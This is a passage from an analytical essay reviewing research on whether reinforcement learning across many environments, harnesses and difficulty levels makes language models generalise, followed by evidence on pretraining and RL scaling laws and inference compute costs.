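The single-environment model trained only on induction, the closest of the four environments to ordinary coding puzzles. The mixed model did clearly better on mathematics benchmarks, which neither model had trained on. On coding benchmarks, the kind of task the single-environment model had specialised in, the mixed model was slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better when it had ten attempts and only one needed to succeed.

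More data of the same kind helped much less. Performance levelled off early whether the model trained on 25,000 real coding problems or 81,000. Adding 20,000 induction problems to the 25,000 improved its coding but left its mathematics about the same or slightly worse. Sancaktar and colleagues averaged these runs over three random seeds, so the results are less likely to be due to chance than those of single runs.

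They also varied depth by training only on easy, medium or hard problems. Medium problems gave the best balance. Easy ones produced quick gains that seemed to come from overfitting, and the model earned rewards so rarely on hard ones that it learned slowly. Harder training tasks therefore don't necessarily give better results.

### Does Forge show that diversity drives generalisation?

In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that task diversity drives generalisation more than data quantity does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to ten optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities or packing a knapsack. These problems have no known efficient method for finding the best answer. They then tested the model on logic, mathematics, science questions and following instructions.

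| Training tasks | Average over five outside benchmarks |
|---|---|
| none | 50.4 |
| 1 (routes only, best mix of difficulties) | 52.9 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 52.9 |
| 7 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 53.6 |

The design is reasonable, because the model with ten tasks had less than a third as much data per task as the model with three. But the claim rests on a difference of 0.6 points, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much the average varies by chance. Other choices changed the average by more than that. With routes as the only task, it ranged from 51.5 to 52.9 depending on the mix of easy and hard problems and the order of training. With all ten tasks, it was 52.9, 53.5 and 53.6 under three RL algorithms.

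Training on a single task gained 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for training on all ten. This is evidence that training on one optimisation problem can improve performance on other tasks, but only weak evidence that the other nine add anything. Training on mathematics alone scored 53.9, slightly higher than training on all ten, though two of the five benchmarks are mathematical.

The training method mattered far more than the number of tasks. Li and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a larger model's good solutions to the same ten problems. It improved at those problems, but its average on the outside benchmarks fell from 50.4 to 38.4. Adding tasks can therefore make a model less general if it learns them by imitating solutions.

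### When does a new task count as a new environment?

These studies use the word "environment" for rather different things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose definitions based on the rules under which an agent acts. The rules specify what actions it can take, how the world responds, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. A developer can then increase three quantities:

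- Trajectories are records of attempts. More of them means more practice at much the same tasks under the same rules.
- Tasks are goals with their own starting conditions and constraints. More of them means more things to achieve under the same rules.
- Environments are sets of rules. More of them means that the same action may be unavailable, have a different effect or produce different feedback.

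In office software, for example, a developer could record a thousand more attempts to reconcile one set of accounts, add invoicing and payroll as tasks in the same program, or move the agent to another company's program. Zhang and colleagues count an environment as new only if the agent could notice the difference by acting in it, so rewriting a program's code without changing how it behaves would not count.

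By this standard, RLVE mostly adds tasks. In all 400 environments, the model reads a question, writes an answer and receives a score. The four coding environments are similar. Neither study tests whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar tool or a world that responds in unexpected ways, as an office worker must when software changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that models can learn this only by practicing under many different rules, but their position paper includes no experiment comparing the three kinds of scaling.

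### Adding tools, interfaces and scenes

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing the rules. They used AI agents to build 85 environments, each with its own database and tools, in seven domains including commerce, finance and travel. They then trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 and 85 environments. At all three model sizes, scores on a test of tool use over several turns rose with each increase in the number of environments.

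Xu and colleagues see diminishing returns because performance improved more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so even if every environment helped equally, the second gain would be only 40% of the first. The range of 50 to 85 is also too narrow to show where a curve flattens.

Their comparison with two other synthetic sets of environments, AWM and EnvScaler, is more informative about the number of environments. All three projects trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. The overall score in the table below averages several tool-use benchmarks. The other three scores are from one of those benchmarks, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company.

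| Training set | Environments | Training tasks | Overall | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 21.9 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 13.2 |

Training on the largest set of environments made the model slightly worse overall, and training on the smallest set gave the best results. This comparison shows that the number of environments predicts little without information about their quality. Fewer environments aren't necessarily better, because the projects also differ in how they generated tasks and trained the model.

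After EnvFactory training, the 8-billion-parameter model improved a lot on airline tasks and slightly on retail tasks, both of which are close to domains in the training set. Its score on telecoms, which is not one of the seven training domains, fell by almost nine points, and the two smaller models also got worse at telecoms. This may mean that the gains don't transfer well to unfamiliar domains. The tests are small and there may be another explanation, but the results show that the average score can rise even when performance on one kind of task falls.

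EnvFactory also bears on how much human work it takes to cover more kinds of tasks. Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading language models build environments for RLVE, but found that they needed people to keep the questions unambiguous and the checks reliable. For EnvFactory, Xu and colleagues automated the process by having one agent test what another had built and return errors for correction. If that works for harder jobs, widening coverage will take much less human work. Both projects rely on results that a program can check, however, and Zeng and colleagues regard tasks without such a check, such as creative writing, as an open problem.

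An agent also works through a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, shows it the results and manages its memory. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the harness. They made three versions of each of five parts, giving 243 possible combinations: the system prompt, the tool interface, the feedback shown to the model, the handling of its memory and the workflow. They trained models on 18 of these harnesses, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared together equally often. They then tested the models on 18 others and on Claude Code, a commercial coding harness not used in training.

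With the same pool of tasks and number of training steps, training in 18 harnesses instead of one raised the average score by 3.0 to 9.2 points, depending on the model and the RL algorithm. Training in a single harness sometimes made a model worse elsewhere. On one set of professional tasks in Claude Code, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.8% before training, 5.8% after training in one harness and 14.8% after training in 18.

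These models trained on no extra kinds of task, so the gain came from not depending on one way of presenting the work. Some apparent failures to transfer to new tasks may therefore be failures to cope with a new interface. Bai and colleagues' remedy for such failures is fairly easy to apply, since a developer can reuse the same tasks in every harness.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with a robot model that could already follow many commands in everyday language, though imperfectly, and trained it further on varying numbers of tasks. When the training was more varied, the model also improved on tasks it had not seen. The gains extended to new scenes and to new types of object, which surprised the researchers more.

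The result depended on how the robot learned. One method copied the robot's own successful attempts. Two others trained a critic, a second network that estimates how promising each action is, and used it either to choose among possible actions or to retrain the robot's model. The methods with a critic generalised much better. Korniak and colleagues also found that having many tasks wasn't enough, because the tasks also had to require different strategies. This fits the theoretical condition that training tasks must together use everything a new task needs. The researchers call generalisation to arbitrary tasks unrealistic in practice and chose test tasks related to the trained ones.

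### Small models that have already read the textbook

All the language models in these experiments may have read about the puzzles during pretraining, including the ones researchers kept out of RL. RLVE includes a puzzle from China's 2018 national informatics olympiad, and Forge uses standard textbook algorithm problems. This earlier exposure doesn't explain why one training set beats another, since the models being compared all start from the same pretrained model. But the additional training may only make the model better at using what it has already learned.

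In Forge, the model's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 33.3% to 37.4% after training on optimisation problems. Problems about routes and knapsacks contain no chemistry, so the model can't have learned the science from them. If the gain is more than chance, the training probably made the model reason more carefully with facts it already had. This is a useful kind of transfer, but what the model learned in pretraining limits how far it can go.

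Model size is the other large uncertainty. The experiments that directly compared training on one environment with training on many used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. A larger model might gain more from varied practice because it can represent more of what the tasks share, or less because pretraining has already taught it most of that. Forge gives slight evidence that the gain doesn't shrink rapidly with size. Training on its ten tasks raised the outside average by 3.3 points in a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.2 in the 7-billion-parameter one. But Forge compared training on ten tasks with training on none, so this result doesn't show what diversity adds at the larger size.

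Developers of the largest models disclose much less about this, though DeepSeek is a partial exception. Its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), a model with over 600 billion parameters, describes generating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for RL. RL in synthetic environments that required many different tools improved the model on three benchmarks of general tool use, while RL restricted to coding and search did not. DeepSeek varied the kind of environment and not the number, so the comparison can't show where returns diminish. But it suggests that even a very large model needed practice fairly close to the tasks it would face.

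## Experiments that train deeply in one domain and test in others

If practice in one field taught a model to reason well in general, developers could skip training it in most other fields. Researchers test this by training a model with RL on a single subject and testing it on others. They also test depth within one kind of task by training on easy or short problems and testing on hard or long ones.

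### Does mathematics help with puzzles?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. The mathematics problems were competition-style questions and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training on the competition-style questions raised the average on two puzzle tests from 9.07% to 24.08% but lowered the average on coding from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training on Countdown raised the puzzle average to 21.13% and lowered the coding average to 29.6%. These results are for a base model, which had only been pretrained before this training.

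Most of the puzzle gain came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who has which house, pet and so on. The base model's score on these rose from 0.27% to 21.46%. Training on code instead raised it to 31.24%, even though it lowered scores on every mathematics test and on the other puzzle test. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions scored 31.50% without any of this RL. So the base model probably struggled with zebra puzzles mainly because it didn't present its answers properly, rather than because its logic was weak. The other puzzle test, about working out who is lying, is somewhat better evidence of transfer. Scores on it rose from 17.9% to 26.7% in the base model and from 10.1% to 25.0% in the instruction-following one.

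The harm to coding is also hard to interpret. After training on the competition-style questions, the base model improved on one coding test, from 70.1% to 82.0%, and got much worse on the other, from 64.8% to 39.2%. A real loss of programming skill would probably have lowered both scores. Li and colleagues found that using a different prompt template in testing than in training could severely reduce scores, so some of the loss may come from the prompt format. Transfer was uneven even within mathematics. Training on the competition-style questions lowered the base model's score on Countdown from 1.05% to 0.04%.

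*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The table shows the gains over each training run, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
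| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by about 20 points whatever the model trained on, while logic and puzzles each improved mainly when the model trained on them. Yang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics but much less about logic and puzzles, so almost any RL would elicit mathematical ability the model already had.

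The table probably overstates transfer, because the starting scores are oddly low. The model began at about 40% on the mathematics test. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the same untrained model at 71.6% on the same test, which is higher than any of the four training runs reached. Yang and colleagues' separate final evaluation gave higher scores, so the test settings clearly matter a lot. On the science test, the model began at 8% to 11%, and after training on mathematics or logic it was still below the 25% that guessing would get on four-option questions. Much of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning to finish its answers and put them in the place that gets graded.

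Yang and colleagues also found that the order of training mattered. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83% and 41% on the two tests, while the reverse order gave 77% and 25%. A model trained on a mix of mathematics, science and logic from the start did slightly worse in mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone, but better in science and logic than the models that specialised in those. The domains interfered much less when the model learned them together, which is encouraging for joint scaling.

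The largest transfers come from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Training on games instead raised algebra accuracy by 21.8 points, even though the model made little progress at the games. It's hard to see what algebra a model could learn from games it can't play, so this looks more like a general improvement in how it answers questions. Some scores fell slightly. For example, algebra training lowered the model's score on a text version of ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, by 2.3 points, but the score started at only 6.5%, so this could be chance.

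Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Qwen and Llama, on the same mathematical tasks. Qwen gained 9.7 points on an outside mathematics benchmark, while Llama gained 1.1 despite training for longer. How much a model improves from such training seems to depend heavily on what it had already learned.

### Work without a clear right answer

A program can mark all of these problems, but open-ended tasks, such as writing a briefing note or replying to an angry customer, have no answer key. For those tasks, developers use a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences between responses to score new ones. Yin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using the same RL algorithm and number of prompts. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model after RL on 5,000 prompts.

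| Test | Before RL | Mathematics prompts, checked answers | Chat prompts, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training helped with mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Mathematics training also improved conversation, but far less than chat training. The gap remained in another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, which reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Changing only the reward, by using the reward model on mathematics prompts, added just 4.4 points. The larger gain in conversation required both open-ended prompts and a reward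 for the whole response.

This asymmetry counts against the transfer claim, because developers have the most training tasks in software and mathematics, and they can't rely on those to produce good open-ended work. It is more favorable to the coverage claim, since open-ended work turns out to be trainable. But the model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward model that can pick the better of two chat replies may be unable to distinguish a sound business plan from one that merely reads well, and errors in a plan can take months to show. The conversation scores have a related weakness, because another language model assigned them, though the gap on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting, at 77.0 to 62.8.

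### From easy tasks to hard ones

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues trained agents that take many actions in a row, in five environments. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard, and trained separate agents on each half. These are the success rates of the 7-billion-parameter agents on the hard tasks:

| Environment | Before RL | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
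|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| AlfWorld (household chores) | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Practice on easy tasks produced between 64% and 94% of the gain from practice on hard tasks. That is strong transfer from easy to hard, but "hard" only means that the model being trained usually failed the task beforehand. It already solved some of the hard tasks in every environment, so the experiment doesn't test whether easy practice can teach a model to solve tasks it couldn't solve at all before.

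Training in one environment raised the agents' scores there by 15 to 79 points, but changed their average score in the other four by only −3.2 to +6.7 points. Results for individual pairs of training and test environments varied more. The 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate at shopping rose from 28.6% to 47.1% after training on search, which also involves looking things up, but fell to 10.3% after training in the grid world. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so the agent may have come to rely on the list. The weak transfer is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which covers new goals under familiar rules but not new rules.

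### Why depth may need a bigger network than breadth

*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how much depth and breadth a network can handle. Both terms are narrower here than in AGI forecasts. Depth is the number of steps needed to solve a problem, and breadth is the number of distinct problems of a given size within one family. The title refers to broad, shallow families (boules) and narrow, deep ones (baguettes). Even the broadest family in the paper would usually be considered a single kind of task.

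Their toy task has $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols each. The network sees two symbols and has to decide whether the first leads to the second along a chain. More chains make the task broader, and longer chains make it deeper. The network has a single layer of width $H$, the number of values it uses to represent each symbol. Tong and colleagues measured how large a task it could learn accurately as they made it wider:

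| How the network answers | Depth it can learn | Breadth it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| immediately | grows as $H$ | grows as $H^2$ |
| after listing the symbols in the chain | grows as $\sqrt{H}$ | grows as $H^2$ |

A network four times as wide can handle 16 times as many chains, but the chains can be only four times as long, or twice as long if the network lists the symbols first. The number of weights grows as the square of the width $H$, so doubling breadth takes about twice as many weights, while doubling depth takes four times as many, or 16 times as many with listing. These are growth rates, so they don't mean that a given network can always handle more chains than steps.

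Breadth is easier for the network because it can divide the chains among its units, with each unit responding to only a few. It can't divide up a single chain this way, because a unit must respond alike to all of a chain's symbols to detect that two of them belong together. Listing adds a further difficulty because the network in effect averages its input, and the only sign of a match is that one symbol appears twice. That symbol changes the average less as the list gets longer.

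Listing does have a large advantage. Networks that listed the symbols still answered correctly for pairs further apart than any in training, however many chains there were. The accuracy of networks that answered immediately fell roughly with the square of the number of chains.

We shouldn't apply these rates to frontier models, which have many layers and can write notes or run code instead of keeping track of a whole chain at once. Tong and colleagues present the toy task alongside a larger experiment, but they don't claim that it explains the larger one. In the larger experiment, they fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on logical statements with short proofs, then tested them on ones with longer proofs. Models that wrote out a proof usually did better on the broad families. On the deepest family, models that answered immediately did better by up to 50 percentage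 points, partly because the others often didn't finish their proofs. All of the models learned by imitating proofs they were given, so the result may not hold for models that develop their own way of reasoning through RL.

### Are long tasks really deep?

Developers who want to train for depth need tasks that require it. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua et al., 2026) checks this for terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to do things like install software or repair systems. Dataset builders usually report how many turns a model took, which can overstate depth because a cautious model may take ten turns over something it could have done with one script. Huang and colleagues instead define depth as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the last output. To estimate it, they set a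 turn limit, told the agents what it was, and recorded the smallest limit at which either of two models succeeded.

The researchers sampled 734 tasks from six existing datasets. Of the AI-generated tasks that a model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. One dataset's builders had reported an average of 16.3 turns, but its median depth was 1, meaning that for a typical task an agent could issue every command at once without reading any output. Depth also predicted difficulty better than turn count did. On the two datasets written or reviewed by people, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after controlling for the amount of work, and turn count did not improve the prediction once depth was known.

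Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent build 105 new tasks in real software. The agent carried out each stage before writing the next, and each stage included a step where the usual approach fails. The solved tasks took a median of 45 turns, compared with 5 to 9 in the earlier datasets, and their median depth was 40, compared with 1 or 2. The limits went up in jumps (10, 20, 40, 80), so 40 is a rough figure. It also excludes the nearly half of tasks that the reference model never solved.

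None of the six models passed half of the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best at 47%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 44%, but the comparison didn't include the larger Opus and Astra models. Small differences in reliability at each stage grew over a whole task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each stage about 88% of the time and the weakest model 74%, which compounded to 47% and 16% over six stages.

Training on these tasks has helped only a little so far. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on successful stretches of work, and its scores on two other terminal benchmarks rose from 2.6% to 4.9% and from 3.4% to 9.1%. The model learned by imitation, so these results don't show what RL on deep tasks would achieve. The audit matters more for the scaling claim because, if most "long" training tasks are shallow, developers may have been adding less depth than they thought, and models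 that still struggle with long sequences may have had little practice at them.

### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. In mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, models trained by RL beat their base models when both had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

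Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions widened that range.

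Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why a model trained with plain RL can't learn from problems just beyond its ability. A common RL algorithm samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

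Their solution was to find those problems by sampling 256 attempts, show the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near its limit, and then continue with RL. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. So the range of problems a model can solve isn't fixed at pretraining. But the new ideas came from the teacher, which is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found.

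Yin and colleagues' results are more favourable to RL alone. On a set of 90 competition problems, their trained models beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. That limit weakens this evidence, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed more than 32 attempts to catch up. Yin and colleagues also report that their models had made most of their gains in mathematics and coding after only 1,000 prompts, which seems too few to teach a model much mathematics.

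So in models of this size, RL with checkable answers probably mostly draws out existing abilities. This is less clear for the largest models. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, often after RL on fairly small datasets, and suggested that more RL, and RL over many turns, might do better.

Whether RL teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable also matters less for depth than it first appears. Suppose a task has 40 dependent steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish 1.5% of its attempts, so it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, and by Yue and colleagues' measure it already has the ability. RL that raises its reliability to 99% per step would let it finish 67% of attempts. That would turn a useless agent into a useful one, even if RL taught it nothing new. If the model started at 80% per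 step, it would finish about one attempt in 7,500 and probably fail all 256, so RL that raised it to 99% would seem to have taught it a new ability.

Making a model more reliable at steps it already knows does little to help it in fields that were scarce in its training data. Logic and puzzles gained least from training on other domains, and Yang and colleagues suspected that pretraining had covered them thinly. If that pattern holds for jobs, developers can expect skills to transfer to well-documented occupations with little extra training, but will have to train separately for occupations whose knowledge people seldom write down.

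## What more compute buys, and how long compute can keep growing

Most experiments that varied training tasks used small models, but much of the leading models' ability comes from their size. The biggest driver of progress between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 was applying far more computing power to the same techniques, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. Forecasts of early AGI usually assume that more compute will keep increasing both depth and breadth, and that companies can keep buying it at roughly the recent pace.

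### The Chinchilla formula

The most orderly evidence comes from pretraining. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and arrived at the best-known one, which takes its name from their test model, Chinchilla:

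$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token (fragment of text) that actually came next.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network.
- $D$ is the number of tokens the model reads in training.
- $E$ is a floor, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model.

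The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

$$1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Training takes compute roughly in proportion to $N \times D$. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data therefore cost a hundred times as much compute, and the prediction falls to

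$$1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$$

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next token from about 14% to about 16%, as a geometric average. Although small, this gain halves the part of the loss that any model could remove.

The formula also implies that developers should increase parameters and data at about the same rate. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but used a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests.

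The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a published chart and refitted the formula. At the time they worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the constants less accurate. With the corrected constants, the two predictions become 1.97 and 1.89. The estimated floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82, about as much as the drop in loss originally predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. Loss fell smoothly with scale over the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but the formula is a weak guide to where improvement ends.

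### From lower loss to new abilities

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so a small fall could mean slightly better predictions everywhere, or much better predictions of the few tokens that contain the answer to a hard question. On some benchmarks, scores stay near zero as models grow, then jump, and researchers disagree about why.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps. One holds that abilities emerge suddenly, when a model becomes large enough to learn a particular concept. The other holds that most of these jumps are a mirage produced by all-or-nothing scoring. Under such scoring, small gains in reliability compound, as they do over the steps of a long task. If all 20 tokens of an answer must be right, raising accuracy per token from 90% to 98% raises the share of correct answers from 12% to 67%, although nothing sudden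 has happened inside the model.

Zhao and colleagues found that neither account is complete. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs increased gradually as the networks grew, but training only one network at each size could show either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone doesn't explain them.

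They saw something similar in language models. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, randomised part of each copy differently, and trained each one on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored almost zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while the others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format consistently from the same mixture.

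These models are small, and learning to answer with a letter is a modest ability. But developers train a frontier model about once at each size, so they see only one of the results that training at that size could produce. Average performance over many tasks can be predicted more reliably. For example, OpenAI reported a predictable relationship between training compute and performance on a set of 23 coding problems across five orders of magnitude. A forecast that general ability will rise with compute therefore has much better support than a forecast that a model of a certain size will be able to do a certain job.

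### Measured curves for reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put a growing share of their compute into RL. The amounts were small at first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, RL used most training compute. A developer starting from DeepSeek's ratio could increase RL compute about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. Developers can make this shift only once, and afterwards RL compute can grow no faster than total training compute.

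Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what additional RL achieves. They fitted this S-shaped curve to the success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. (These are not the $A$ and $B$ of the Chinchilla formula.) The paper's own method, ScaleRL, had a steepness of about 2 in one set of runs. At that value, a model that has made half the possible gain reaches 80% of that gain with twice the compute, 94% with four times and 99% with ten times.

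For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method and the model. In an early version of the method, doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that a bigger pretrained model makes RL more productive.

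The main limitation for the scaling claim is that Khatri and colleagues trained mostly on repeated passes through about 52,000 mathematics problems and drew their 1,000 test problems from the same collection. Their curve therefore measures how much of that collection the model can solve. Part of the ceiling may come from using up a fixed set of problems, and new or harder ones might raise it.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same kind of prediction on other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and, in a separate run, on mathematics with some coding problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then checked the forecasts by training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one on which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Meta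 had reported that simpler pattern for the training scores of its Muse Spark model. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run that included coding levelled off. Forecasts for mathematics remained accurate, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. AGI forecasts also need to extrapolate much further than this, over a hundredfold or larger increase in compute.

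Yue and colleagues found that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues saw the same narrowing on most tests, but on BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They prove that RL could produce both the narrowing and the gain just by making some existing strategies more common and others rarer. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model lacked it.

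### Paying for longer thinking

A developer can also spend compute when the model is in use. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, answered coding problems more accurately when it had more time to think, up to 100 times more. Each time its thinking time was multiplied by a fixed factor, its score rose by about the same number of points. OpenAI has since used far more compute this way. It said that its models generated over 100 billion tokens while working on a famous open problem in mathematics, which it claimed they solved.

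In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's published results to compare RL training with longer thinking as uses of compute. He concludes that RL typically needs 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. He attributes the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 to RL starting from very little compute, and he expects further increases on that scale to become impractical soon. Progress would then depend on ever longer thinking, which customers pay for on every task, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers.

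Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but disputes the conclusion for three reasons. First, the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an expensive answer doesn't stay expensive. Second, there is little data on RL scaling. Third, RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and its successor o3, the models Ord relied on. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceilings by changing the method, which gives this last point some support. Epoch AI adds that RL can let models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before.

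Rising compute bills can also be misleading. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that models now use more compute per task partly because they complete larger tasks, which would cost more for people too. In a separate analysis, Redwood estimated that frontier models finish tasks at the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost, and found no increase in that share as models improved. That limit is the length of task a model completes half the time, so the comparison leaves out the cost of finding and repairing failures. Even if including those repairs multiplied the cost several times, the model would still be cheaper than the person. Ord's ratio is a good reason to doubt that more RL alone can sustain the recent pace, but cost doesn't yet seem to be stopping companies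 from using the models they have.

### The growth record

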